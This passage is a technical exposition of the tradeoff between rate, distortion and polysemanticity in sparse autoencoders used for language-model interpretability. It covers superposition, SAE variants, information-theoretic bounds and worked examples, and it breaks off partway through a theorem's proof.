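# The rate-distortion-polysemanticity tradeoff in sparse autoencoders

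## What sparse autoencoders are meant to find

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal workings of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes the numbers the language model computes while processing a text and rewrites them as a short list of active components. Researchers hope that each component stands for one thing a person could name, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. SAEs are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what neural networks compute and how. Training pushes an SAE to rebuild the original numbers accurately while using few components. Training does not directly check whether each component stands for a single concept, and Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, argue that this third property trades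 off against the other two.

### Concepts as directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer it holds a list of d numbers for every token, called the activation, which can be pictured as an arrow in d-dimensional space. In many layers, each number is the output of a single unit, called a neuron.

Most neurons respond to more than one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in an image model responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they call a neuron that responds to only one concept monosemantic.

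The usual explanation begins with the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, made popular. On this view a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and an activation is the sum of the directions of whatever concepts are present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". In symbols,

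x = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ

where x is the activation, each v is the direction of one concept and each c is the strength of that concept in the input. Nearly all the c's are zero for any given token, since a piece of text touches on only a tiny share of the things a model knows about.

The hypothesis also assumes that the directions are nearly orthogonal, meaning nearly at right angles. If two directions are exactly orthogonal, adding more of one concept doesn't change the reading for the other. A space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with d. A network can therefore store far more concepts than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlaps cause interference, meaning that a reading along one concept's direction also picks up a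 little of every overlapping concept that is present.

Sparsity reduces interference between concepts because concepts that are rarely active are rarely active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a tiny network that had to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon.

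Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that people often conflate: that the activation is a weighted sum of concept directions, and that a simple linear readout can recover each concept's strength from it. If at most k of n concepts are present at once, on the order of k² log n neurons are enough for linear readouts of all n, up to a small error. Because n appears only inside the logarithm, the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A nonlinear decoding procedure needs only about k log(n/k) neurons. They also proved that linear readouts cannot do much better than the k² scaling, and that adding a bias and a nonlinearity to the readout barely helps. This matters for SAEs because their encoders are readouts of roughly that kind.

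Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, because there are not enough neurons for each concept to have its own. However, finding polysemantic neurons does not prove that a network uses superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) points out that a network could store its concepts in directions at right angles to each other and still have polysemantic neurons, if those directions are rotated relative to the neurons.

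*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which networks represent all concepts as directions, from a weak form, in which they represent some concepts that way. The strong form has counterexamples. For instance, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, although people still dispute this case because, as Shi and colleagues note, a circle can also come from correlated one-dimensional concepts squeezed into a layer. The weak form has plenty of support but is hard to refute. Whether a concept appears linear can also depend on how one defines it. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear readouts separated black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but separated "my" pieces from "your" pieces with 99% accuracy. An SAE returns a reconstruction whether or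 not the model represents concepts as directions, so any conclusion drawn from the SAE relies on the assumption that it does.

### From activation to code and back

An SAE has a single hidden layer. Each hidden unit is called a latent, a term researchers now prefer because it doesn't imply that the unit matches a real concept. The number of latents, m, is the SAE's width and is normally much larger than d. Every latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it becomes active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. The decoder directions form the dictionary.

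The calculation has two steps:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b_dec

In the first step, multiplying the activation x by the encoder matrix W_enc gives its dot product with each latent's encoder direction. The encoder bias b_enc shifts each result up or down, which makes that latent easier or harder to activate. The function σ then sets most of the results to zero, giving the code z. In the second step, the decoder multiplies each latent's decoder direction by its entry in the code, sums them, and adds a constant offset b_dec. Some versions subtract that offset from x before encoding.

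Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large collection of activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared error between the activation and its reconstruction, and the average of this error is the distortion. The second is an optional penalty on codes with too much activity, weighted by λ. The SAE is trained without labels, so nothing specifies which concepts exist.

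Researchers choose the width before training. Bricken and colleagues tried widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. These widths are not counts of the concepts in the model, because several latents may overlap and some never fire. In tests by Gao and colleagues, up to 90% of latents went dead without countermeasures. With countermeasures, 7% went dead in the 16-million-latent SAE.

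### A small example

Suppose a layer has just two neurons and stores three concepts: "country" as (0.6, 0.8), "French" as (0.8, −0.6) and "question" as (−0.6, 0.8). Three directions can't all be nearly perpendicular in two dimensions, so these interfere more than they would in a real model. The SAE starts with the correct solution. It has three latents, each using one concept's direction as both its encoder and decoder direction, and all biases are zero.

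An input that expresses only "country" has the activation (0.6, 0.8). Both neurons are active, and the second would be just as active for "question", so neither neuron alone identifies the concept. The encoder computes

- country: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1
- French: 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0
- question: −0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.28

The 0.28 is interference, because the input contains no question. What happens to it depends on σ.

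The oldest choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The false 0.28 therefore remains, the decoder returns (0.432, 1.024), and the squared error is 0.0784. Setting the encoder biases to −0.28 would remove the false reading, but it would also lower "country" to 0.72, and the squared error would again be 0.0784. SAEs with ReLU usually carry an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the entries in the code. This penalty reduces small false readings but also shrinks the true ones. For a concept of strength 1 with its own latent, the value of z that minimises (1 − z)² + λz is 1 − λ/2, which is always below the true strength of 1.

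*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) proposed JumpReLU to avoid this. It sets everything below a threshold to zero and passes everything above it unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, the 0.28 becomes 0, "country" stays at 1 and the reconstruction is exact. Each latent learns its own threshold, and the penalty counts active latents instead of summing their sizes. The researcher still has to tune λ to get the desired sparsity.

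TopK, which Gao and colleagues applied to language models, keeps the K largest readings for each input and discards the rest, so it needs no sparsity penalty. With K = 1 it also rebuilds the "country" input exactly. A second input expresses "country" and "French" together, with activation (1.4, 0.2) and readings of 1, 1 and −0.68. With K = 1 the SAE drops one of these two concepts, which gives a squared error of 1. With K = 2 it rebuilds the second input exactly, but it keeps the false reading of 0.28 on the first.

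BatchTopK relaxes the limit by keeping the largest readings across a whole batch of inputs, so only the average number kept per input is fixed (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*). With an average of 1.5 over the two inputs above, the SAE keeps all three readings of 1, and both reconstructions are exact. On GPT-2 Small, Bussmann and colleagues found that some inputs used one latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch, so the code for one input no longer depends on the other inputs in the batch.

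In a TopK SAE, K is the maximum number of latents that any single input may activate, whereas L0, or the rate, is the average number of latents active per input. Because L0 is an average, it can be fractional; it is 1.5 in the BatchTopK example.

### The sparsity-reconstruction plot

When an SAE works, its latents can be very specific. Bricken and colleagues found one for Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The Arabic latent is close to monosemantic. A polysemantic latent's direction would blend several concepts, which is the problem in neurons that SAEs are meant to fix.

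Inspecting latents one at a time is slow, so researchers mostly compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active latents (L0). They train each kind of SAE at several levels of sparsity to get the points. For a given method and width, fewer active latents generally means more error, so each method traces a curve, and a lower curve is better. Gao and colleagues used such plots to show that TopK outperforms ReLU at a width of 32,768. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used them to show that JumpReLU matches or outperforms TopK on three layers of Google's Gemma 2 9B.

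These comparisons are useful because an SAE that reconstructs activations badly has missed part of what the model represents. Even the 16-million-latent SAE loses a good deal of information. When Gao and colleagues fed its reconstructions back into GPT-4, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

The plot does not show where the latents point. In a footnote, Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input, which could have a latent for every possible activation. It would be perfectly sparse and accurate but would explain nothing. In 2023, Bricken's team looked for a single number to judge their SAEs by and found none that satisfied them. They tried a measure of total information, but it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed, so they relied partly on manual inspection.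 More recently, *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, found that one design, the Matryoshka SAE, was far better at separating concepts despite slightly worse reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the wrong dictionary can even look better on the plot than the right one.

Mencattini and colleagues describe the gap in terms of what an explanation should be: faithful to the activation, short, and interpretable. The plot covers the first two, and SAEs that do well on both routinely have latents that mix concepts. (Their measure of polysemanticity, P, is zero only when every latent lines up with a single concept.)

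This would have been surprising in 2023, when Bricken and colleagues thought SAEs would avoid polysemanticity because SAEs train on squared error instead of next-token prediction. They had worked out that next-token prediction may favor polysemantic neurons in the language model itself. In their example, one neuron is available for four concepts that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires on one concept and about 0.7 if it fires on two without telling them apart.

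The two-neuron example shows that minimizing squared error can favor a latent that blends two concepts. When the input contains both "country" and "French" and only one latent can be active, the correct dictionary leaves a squared error of 1. Replacing the "country" latent with one that points along (1.4, 0.2), the sum of the two concepts, reduces that error to 0. But it also raises the error on an input with "country" alone from 0 to 0.5, so which dictionary has the lower average error depends on how often the two concepts occur together.

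## How the three-way tradeoff is defined

Mencattini and colleagues start from information theory, which treats compression as communication. A sender wants to give a receiver a close approximation of an activation x. Both have the same trained SAE. The sender runs the encoder and transmits only the code z, and the receiver runs the decoder on z to get the reconstruction x̂. The length of the code is the rate, and the error in x̂ is the distortion.

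Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, worked out how low the rate can go for a given distortion. His rate-distortion function is

R(D) = min I(X; X̂), subject to E[d(X, X̂)] ≤ D

Here d is the error on one input and E is the average over inputs. I(X; X̂) is the mutual information, the average number of bits of information that the reconstruction contains about the original input. The minimum is over every way of turning inputs into reconstructions, including random ones.

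*Rethinking Lossy Compression* (Blau and Michaeli, 2019) gives the formula for a simple case, a source that produces 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Sending these digits without error takes about 0.47 bits per digit. If the receiver may get 5% of them wrong, about 0.18 bits are enough. At 10%, the sender needn't send anything, because the receiver can always guess 0. For any source, R(D) never rises as the permitted distortion grows. It is also convex, so each further cut in distortion requires at least as many extra bits as the previous cut of the same size.

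The SAE version keeps the form and changes the ingredients:

R\*(D₀) = inf { R(θ) : θ in Θ, D(θ) ≤ D₀ }

where θ stands for all the weights and biases of one SAE and Θ for the class of SAEs under consideration, such as all TopK SAEs of a certain width. R(θ) is the average number of active latents and D(θ) is the mean squared error. The infimum, inf, is the lowest rate that SAEs in the class reach or come arbitrarily close to. Shannon allowed any encoder and decoder, but an SAE must use its simple encoder and add up fixed directions. The curves on a sparsity-reconstruction plot are estimates of R\* that may lie too high, since training doesn't always find the best SAE in the class.

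Using the number of active latents as the rate is a convention. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) writes the same kind of function with the L1 penalty as the rate. With that penalty, doubling the length of every decoder direction and halving every entry in the code halves the rate without changing the reconstructions. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) prevents this by fixing the length of the decoder directions at 1. Counting active latents also avoids the problem, but it assigns the same rate to an active latent whether the receiver has to identify it among a hundred latents or a million.

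### Counting bits instead of latents

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, count the bits in the message. They apply the minimum description length principle, a version of Occam's razor that prefers the explanation that takes the fewest bits to state. In their setup the receiver doesn't yet have the decoder, so the sender transmits it once, followed by a code for each activation. Over a large dataset the one-time cost of the decoder becomes negligible. The cost of one code is then at most about

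L0 × (B + log₂ m)

where B is the number of bits for the strength of an active latent and log₂ m is the number of bits needed to identify it among m latents.

For an open-source SAE trained on GPT-2, with a width of 25,000 and 65 active latents per token, this comes to 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending the layer's 768 raw numbers at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. This comparison somewhat overstates the SAE's advantage, because the SAE captures only 93% of the variance in the activations and the raw numbers capture all of it.

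The formula also penalizes the extreme case that Gao's team raised, an SAE so wide that it has a latent for every possible activation. Its L0 is 1, the lowest useful value. But with 50,257 possible tokens and texts 128 tokens long, identifying the latent takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999 bits, and the strength adds another 7. (Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits, the result of multiplying by 7 instead of adding it.) So the sparsest SAE has a longer description than the ordinary one.

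They tested the idea on images of handwritten digits by training SAEs of many widths and sparsities to the same reconstruction error. The SAE that gave the shortest description had intermediate sparsity, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. The latents of sparser SAEs resembled whole digits from the dataset, while those of denser SAEs represented small fragments.

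Counting bits instead of active latents can also change whether an SAE with merged latents, whose decoder directions are sums of concepts, scores better. Suppose concepts A and B are each present on 10% of inputs. One SAE has one latent for each concept. A second SAE has three latents, for A alone, B alone and A + B, at most one of which is active on any input. Both reconstruct every input exactly. The second SAE always has the lower L0, because it uses one latent when both concepts are present, while the first uses two.

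The number of bits depends on how often A and B occur together. If they are independent, they coincide on 1% of inputs, and the two-latent SAE, which keeps them separate, needs slightly fewer bits per input (about 0.94) than the three-latent SAE (about 0.95). If they coincide on 5% of inputs, the three-latent SAE, which adds a merged latent, needs only 0.86 bits, fewer than the two-latent SAE. Minimizing description length therefore removes the automatic preference for merging, but it still favors merging when concepts are strongly correlated.

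L0 and the number of bits also favor different ways of encoding hierarchical features. Every bird is an animal, and an ordinary SAE can keep L0 low by having one latent for "bird" and another for "animal other than a bird", which never fire together. A scheme that sends "animal" first, and "bird" only if there is an animal, has a higher L0 because it activates more latents, but it takes fewer bits.

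*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) uses description length to compare SAEs with models that group directions into blocks, so that a concept can occupy a small region instead of a single line. Larger blocks always reconstruct better, so the paper fixes the distortion and adds up the bits needed to describe which blocks are active, the values inside them, the leftover error and the dictionary. Much of the advantage of blocks comes from needing fewer bits to identify which ones are active. Identifying 10 active blocks of three directions among 1,000 takes about 78 bits, while identifying 30 separate directions among 3,000 takes about 239. On DINOv3, a vision model, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions, and all the block descriptions were shorter than an ordinary SAE's.

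A person may still be unable to read a short description. Ayonrinde and colleagues add a requirement, independent additivity, that someone should be able to understand each latent by itself and then combine the meanings. Any SAE with an ordinary linear decoder meets this requirement in the sense that each latent adds its own vector. This is also true of a latent for A + B, so the requirement doesn't exclude merged latents.

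### Why two axes are too few

The example with A and B shows that rate and distortion don't measure whether each latent represents one concept. The two SAEs return identical reconstructions, so no measure of the difference between x and x̂ can distinguish them. Their rates differ, but the SAE with the merged latent has the lower one. Someone who wants one concept per latent therefore has to measure that directly.

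Earlier research on autoencoders ran into a similar problem. Researchers usually judge variational autoencoders by a single score that adds rate and distortion. In *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017) found that models with similar scores behaved very differently, and that some with powerful decoders ignored the code altogether. They recommended reporting rate and distortion separately. In *Recent Advances in Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Bachem and Lucic (2018) argued that reporting both is still not enough, because a representation can have exactly the desired rate and distortion and still be useless for a particular task. They proposed usefulness as a third axis.

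The closest model for the SAE tradeoff comes from image compression. An image codec that minimizes squared error at a low bit rate tends to produce blurry pictures, since a blur is a safe average of the sharp pictures that the original might have been. Blau and Michaeli added a limit on how unnatural the output may look:

R(D, P) = min I(X; X̂), subject to E[d(X, X̂)] ≤ D and δ(p_X, p_X̂) ≤ P

In the formula, P stands for perception. The divergence δ measures how far the distribution of reconstructions is from the distribution of real images, and P = 0 means the two match exactly. Output can look natural without being accurate. For example, a decoder that ignores the message and returns a random real photograph has perfect perceptual quality but very high distortion.

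The source that produces 1s a tenth of the time shows the conflict. If the sender transmits nothing, the receiver can always guess 0 and be wrong only 10% of the time, but its output never contains a 1. To match how often the source produces 1s, the receiver has to output them at random a tenth of the time, which raises the error rate to 18%.

Blau and Michaeli proved that R(D, P) never rises when either limit loosens, and that it is convex for most common choices of divergence. They also proved that, under a mild condition, demanding perfect perceptual quality strictly raises the required rate at some level of distortion. When distortion is measured by squared error, achieving perfect perceptual quality at the same rate at most doubles the distortion. In their experiments with 98 small networks trained on handwritten digits, the tradeoff was worst at low rates. At two bits per digit, the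 networks trained for natural output drew convincing digits, but most were the wrong digit.

*An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) describes coding theorems showing that actual compression schemes can reach the rate-distortion-perception function, which was unclear in 2019. It also covers a stricter requirement, that whole sequences of reconstructions have the same distribution as whole sequences of originals. Under this requirement, if the sender and receiver share no source of randomness, achieving perfect perceptual quality exactly doubles the minimum squared error.

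Mencattini and colleagues adapt Blau and Michaeli's rate-distortion-perception tradeoff by replacing perception with polysemanticity. The analogy has limits, because perceptual quality is a property of the output, while polysemanticity is a property of the dictionary that produces the output. Polysemanticity also can't be defined without specifying the concepts.

### The assumed source of the data

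The definition assumes a data-generating process. As in the linear representation hypothesis, x is the sum c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ, but each c is either 0 or 1, so a concept is present or absent and doesn't vary in strength. The process also includes the probability of every combination of concepts. With three concepts there are eight combinations, including the one in which none is present. The frequencies of the individual concepts don't determine these probabilities, because two concepts that are each present on 10% of inputs may always occur together or never.

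Synthetic benchmarks use richer processes to generate data. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations from 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions. The concepts vary in strength, correlate with each other and form hierarchies in which, for example, "dog" can be active only when "animal" is. The binary version is much less realistic, but it lets us write an SAE's error directly in terms of how often concepts occur together.

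### Measuring polysemanticity

To measure polysemanticity, Mencattini and colleagues compare each latent's direction with every concept and keep the best match. If wᵢ is the direction of latent i, then

P = average over the m latents of [1 − max over ℓ of cos²(wᵢ, v_ℓ)]

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 or −1 when they lie on the same line and 0 when they are orthogonal. The formula applies to either the encoder or the decoder directions, and adding the two results gives a score for the whole SAE. The values below are for one set of directions.

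- A latent that points along v₁ has a squared cosine of 1 with that concept, so it contributes 0.
- An equal blend of two orthogonal concepts points along v₁ + v₂. Its length is √2, so its cosine with either concept is 1/√2 and its squared cosine is 1/2. It contributes 1/2.
- An equal blend of three orthogonal concepts has a cosine of 1/√3 with each, a squared cosine of 1/3, and contributes 2/3.

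An equal blend of k orthogonal concepts contributes 1 − 1/k to the score. An uneven blend, such as a latent along v₁ + 0.2v₂, contributes less, in this case about 0.04. Overlap between concepts also lowers the contribution. In the two-neuron example, "country" and "question" have a cosine of 0.28, so an equal blend of them contributes 0.36 instead of 0.5.

P is an average, so one badly mixed latent hardly affects it in a wide SAE. If one of 1,000 latents is an equal blend of two orthogonal concepts and the rest are perfect, P is 0.0005. The average also counts every latent equally, whether it fires on half of all inputs or never. A latent that is orthogonal to every concept contributes 1, more than any blend of concepts, even though it mixes nothing.

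P also doesn't account for missing or duplicate concepts. An SAE with a thousand copies of the "country" latent and nothing else has P = 0. The distortion would show that other concepts are missing, but neither P nor the distortion would show directly that 999 of the latents are redundant. P depends only on the latents' directions, so it doesn't detect when a latent points exactly at its concept but fires at the wrong times because its threshold is badly set.

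The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), a more common score for SAEs on synthetic data, is sensitive to duplicates. It pairs latents with concepts one to one, choosing the best overall matching, and averages the strength of the matches. O'Neill and colleagues use it for both the dictionary and the codes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the absolute cosine between decoder directions and concepts, averaged over as many pairs as the smaller set allows. The table shows P and their version of MCC for four small dictionaries for three orthogonal concepts.

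| Decoder directions | P | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | 0 | 1 |
| v₁, v₁, v₂ | 0 | 0.67 |
| v₁ + v₂, v₂, v₃ | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| v₁, v₂ | 0 | 1 |

The dictionary with a merged latent does better on MCC than the one with a duplicate, but worse on P. Mencattini and colleagues say they don't use MCC because a redundant dictionary can be perfectly monosemantic and still score badly. MCC also gives the two-latent dictionary in the last row a perfect score, although v₃ is missing. *SynthSAEBench* reports a separate uniqueness score, which is the number of different concepts that are the best match for at least one latent, divided by the number of latents. This score is 2/3 for the dictionary with the duplicate.

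All of these scores require knowing the true concepts, so researchers can't compute them for a language model and have to rely on substitutes.

### The function and the monotonicity theorem

With the three quantities defined, the rate-distortion-polysemanticity function is

R\*(D₀, P₀) = inf { R(θ) : θ in Θ, D(θ) ≤ D₀, P(θ) ≤ P₀ }

The three-way tradeoff is defined by the lowest rate available to a given class of SAEs when distortion is at most D₀ and polysemanticity is at most P₀. If no SAE in the class meets both limits, the value is infinite. Setting P₀ = 0 requires every latent to align with a single concept. Setting P₀ = ∞ removes the polysemanticity limit and gives R\*(D₀), the lowest rate under the distortion limit alone.

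The basic theorem is that R\*(D₀, P₀) cannot rise as P₀ grows. To prove it, fix D₀ and take two polysemanticity budgets P₁ ≤ P₂. Let F₁ be the set of SAEs in Θ with D(θ) ≤ D₀ and P(θ) ≤ P₁, and let F₂ be the same set with P₂ in place of P₁.

1. Any SAE in F₁ has P(θ) ≤ P₁ ≤ P₂, so it also belongs to F₂. F₁ is therefore contained in F₂.
2. R\*(D₀, P₂) is the infimum of the rate over F₂, so no SAE in F₂ has a lower rate. Since F₁ lies inside F₂, no SAE in F₁ has a lower rate either.
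3. R\*(D₀, P₂) is thus a lower bound on the rates in F₁. R\*(D₀, P₁) is the greatest such lower bound, so R\*(D₀, P₂) ≤ R\*(D₀, P₁).

If F₁ is empty, R\*(D₀, P₁) is infinite and the inequality holds anyway. This completes the proof.

If either the distortion limit D₀ or the polysemanticity limit P₀ is loosened while the other stays fixed, the lowest achievable rate can't rise, because every autoencoder that met the tighter limit also meets the looser one. For the same reason, the lowest achievable distortion at a fixed rate can't rise as the polysemanticity limit loosens.

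The theorem is very weak because it is a fact about adding a constraint to any minimization problem. The proof needs no assumptions about the concepts, their probabilities or the SAE. It also never uses the definition of P, so it would work for any other function of θ.

The inequality also allows monosemanticity to leave the best achievable reconstruction and efficiency unchanged, as Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the concepts are orthogonal and never occur together, the SAE has one latent for each, and the decoder adds no constant offset. The monosemantic SAE then reconstructs everything exactly and uses one latent whenever a concept is present. No SAE can reconstruct everything exactly with fewer active latents, so R\*(0, 0) = R\*(0, ∞). Yet at one point Mencattini and colleagues say the theorem implies that better monosemanticity must make reconstruction or efficiency worse.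 The inequality implies only that better monosemanticity can't improve the best achievable values. Blau and Michaeli's result is stronger because it includes a condition under which their constraint makes those values strictly worse.

Where there is a tradeoff, calculating its size requires further assumptions about the concepts and the latents, beyond those in the theorem. The theorem compares the best possible SAEs under different constraints. It doesn't predict the results of training, because a trained SAE may be far from the best. A new training method could lower the rate, distortion and polysemanticity of such an SAE all at once without contradicting the theorem.

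## What a strictly monosemantic dictionary costs

Mencattini and colleagues quantify the tradeoff by simplifying the data and the SAE until they can count every error by hand. Under their assumptions, a monosemantic SAE uses exactly one active latent for each concept it reconstructs and adds exactly one unit of squared error for each concept it misses. Merged latents can do better, and the difference is how much performance the SAE loses by being monosemantic.

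### The four assumptions

The concept directions are orthogonal and have length 1, so the dot product of an activation with a concept's direction is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. Without interference, these dot products identify exactly which concepts produced the activation. But orthogonality also rules out superposition, which SAEs were invented to handle.

All biases are zero, so a monosemantic SAE can't use the decoder bias to reduce its error without adding an active latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with a single latent on two independent concepts, one present on 25% of inputs and the other on 20%. The latent learned the more common concept cleanly, and the decoder bias represented the other at a strength of 0.2. This is the best constant guess for a concept present 20% of the time, and it lowers that concept's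 average squared error from 0.2 to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Since neither the rate nor P includes the bias, setting it to zero somewhat overstates the error that monosemanticity requires.

Monosemantic SAEs have tied weights: each latent's encoder direction equals its decoder direction. Otherwise, a latent could activate on one concept and add another to the reconstruction. A similar mismatch occurs in absorption. A general concept's latent keeps the right decoder direction, but its encoder gains a negative component of a more specific concept, so the latent does not activate when the specific concept is present.

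Mencattini and colleagues argue that tying costs a monosemantic SAE nothing. Take any monosemantic SAE and switch off each latent on the inputs where its decoder's concept is absent. This can only lower the error. Then replace all latents that add the same concept with a single one. Neither the rate nor the distortion has risen, and there is now one latent per concept. (They also call monosemanticity and tied weights equivalent, which is too strong, because a merged latent can have tied weights too.)

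The last assumption is that each latent's direction is a plain sum of concepts, and that the reconstruction contains each concept either completely or not at all. A latent can stand for A or for A + B, but not for A + 0.25B. Trained SAEs violate this. When Chanin and colleagues let one concept appear only in the presence of another, their single latent included the dependent concept at about a quarter of the main concept's strength. The assumption is useful because it leaves only finitely many outcomes to compare, but it also allows firing rules that a real encoder may be unable to implement. For instance, a merged latent for A + B is allowed to fire only when both concepts are present, but a bias-free encoder pointing along A + B gives a positive reading for either one alone.

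### Rate and distortion add up to a constant

Let S be the set of concepts present in an input, and let I be the set of concepts for which a monosemantic SAE has a latent. Each concept in I has one latent, which fires only when that concept is present. Let Ŝ be the set of concepts in the reconstruction. Every concept in Ŝ is in both S and I.

1. The difference between the activation and its reconstruction is the sum of the directions of the missed concepts. These are orthogonal and have length 1, so the squared error equals the number of missed concepts, |S| − |Ŝ|.
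2. Each reconstructed concept takes one active latent, so the number of active latents is |Ŝ|.
3. The two add up to |S| on every input. Averaging over inputs gives

D + R = E|S|

The right-hand side is the expected number of active concepts, which depends only on the data, not on the width or cap. A monosemantic SAE can reduce its distortion by 0.1 only by raising its rate by 0.1. If some of its latents also fire when their concepts are absent, the sum is higher, because every false firing adds 1 to both the number of active latents and the squared error.

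The identity suggests that a high enough rate could remove all the distortion, but that also takes enough latents. The SAE misses a concept outside I every time the concept occurs, so

D ≥ sum of P(c_ℓ = 1) over the concepts ℓ not in I

where P(c_ℓ = 1) is the probability that concept ℓ is present. The distortion equals this floor if the SAE reconstructs every concept in I whenever it occurs. The best choice for an SAE with m latents is to keep the m most common concepts. Only the frequencies of individual concepts affect this floor. For a monosemantic SAE, it matters how often concepts occur together only if the limit on active latents forces it to drop some of them.

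These results determine the whole frontier for P = 0. If D₀ is below the lowest possible floor, no monosemantic SAE qualifies and R\*(D₀, 0) is infinite. Otherwise,

R\*(D₀, 0) = E|S| − (the largest achievable monosemantic distortion that does not exceed D₀)

There are finitely many combinations of concepts and finitely many ways to reconstruct them, so only finitely many distortions are achievable. As D₀ increases, the lowest rate stays constant until D₀ reaches the next achievable value, and then it drops. The frontier is therefore a staircase, although the achievable points lie on a straight line. Shannon's function has no steps because it allows random choices. Flipping a weighted coin to choose between two SAEs for each input would reach any point on the line between them.

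### A worked example

Suppose there are three concepts, with these probabilities:

| Concepts present | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| A alone | 0.05 |
| B alone | 0.05 |
| A and B | 0.20 |
| C alone | 0.25 |
| A, B and C | 0.05 |

Each concept is present in 30% of inputs, so an input contains 0.90 concepts on average. A and B usually occur together, while C usually occurs alone.

A monosemantic SAE with two latents has to leave out one of the three concepts. With latents for A and C and a cap of 2, it reconstructs both whenever they occur, which gives a rate of 0.60, but it never reconstructs B, which gives a distortion of 0.30. The other two pairs give the same rate and distortion because the three concepts are equally common.

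With three latents, the rate and distortion depend on the cap. At a cap of 1, one latent fires on every input that contains at least one concept, so the rate is 0.60. The SAE misses one concept when A and B occur together and two when all three concepts occur, so the distortion is 0.20 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.30. At a cap of 2, it misses one concept only when all three occur. At a cap of 3, it misses none.

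| Monosemantic latents | Cap K | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| A, B and C | 2 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| A, B and C | 3 | 0.90 | 0 |

Rate and distortion add up to 0.90 in every row, as the identity requires. The rows also show part of the staircase. Any distortion limit from 0.05 to 0.29 requires a rate of 0.85, while a limit of 0.30 requires only 0.60. The third latent also brings no benefit at a cap of 1, where three latents give the same rate and distortion as two latents with a cap of 2.

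A dictionary could instead have one latent for A + B, which fires when both are present, and another for C. It reconstructs everything except A alone and B alone, so its distortion is 0.10. Its rate is 0.20 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.55. Distortion plus rate is 0.65, compared with the minimum of 0.90 for a monosemantic SAE.

At a width of two, a monosemantic SAE can't get its distortion below 0.30, so it can't match the merged dictionary however high the rate is. A decoder bias would narrow this gap but not close it. A bias of 0.3 along the missing concept's direction would lower the monosemantic SAE's distortion from 0.30 to 0.21, while the best bias for the merged dictionary would lower its distortion only from 0.10 to 0.095.

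### The rate-tax theorem

The monosemantic SAE needs a third latent to match the merged dictionary. It also needs a higher rate. Mencattini and colleagues calculate the increase, which they call the rate tax.

Consider all SAEs of a given width that satisfy the assumptions, and let k be a limit on the average number of active latents. Let D∞ be the lowest distortion that any of them, merged or not, reaches with R ≤ k. The theorem has two conditions:

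- at least one monosemantic SAE of this width has a distortion of D∞ or less
- no monosemantic SAE with R ≤ k has a distortion of D∞ or less.

Let δ be the largest distortion among the monosemantic SAEs that do at least as well as D∞. Then every one of those SAEs satisfies

R ≥ E|S| − δ > k

The proof takes three steps.

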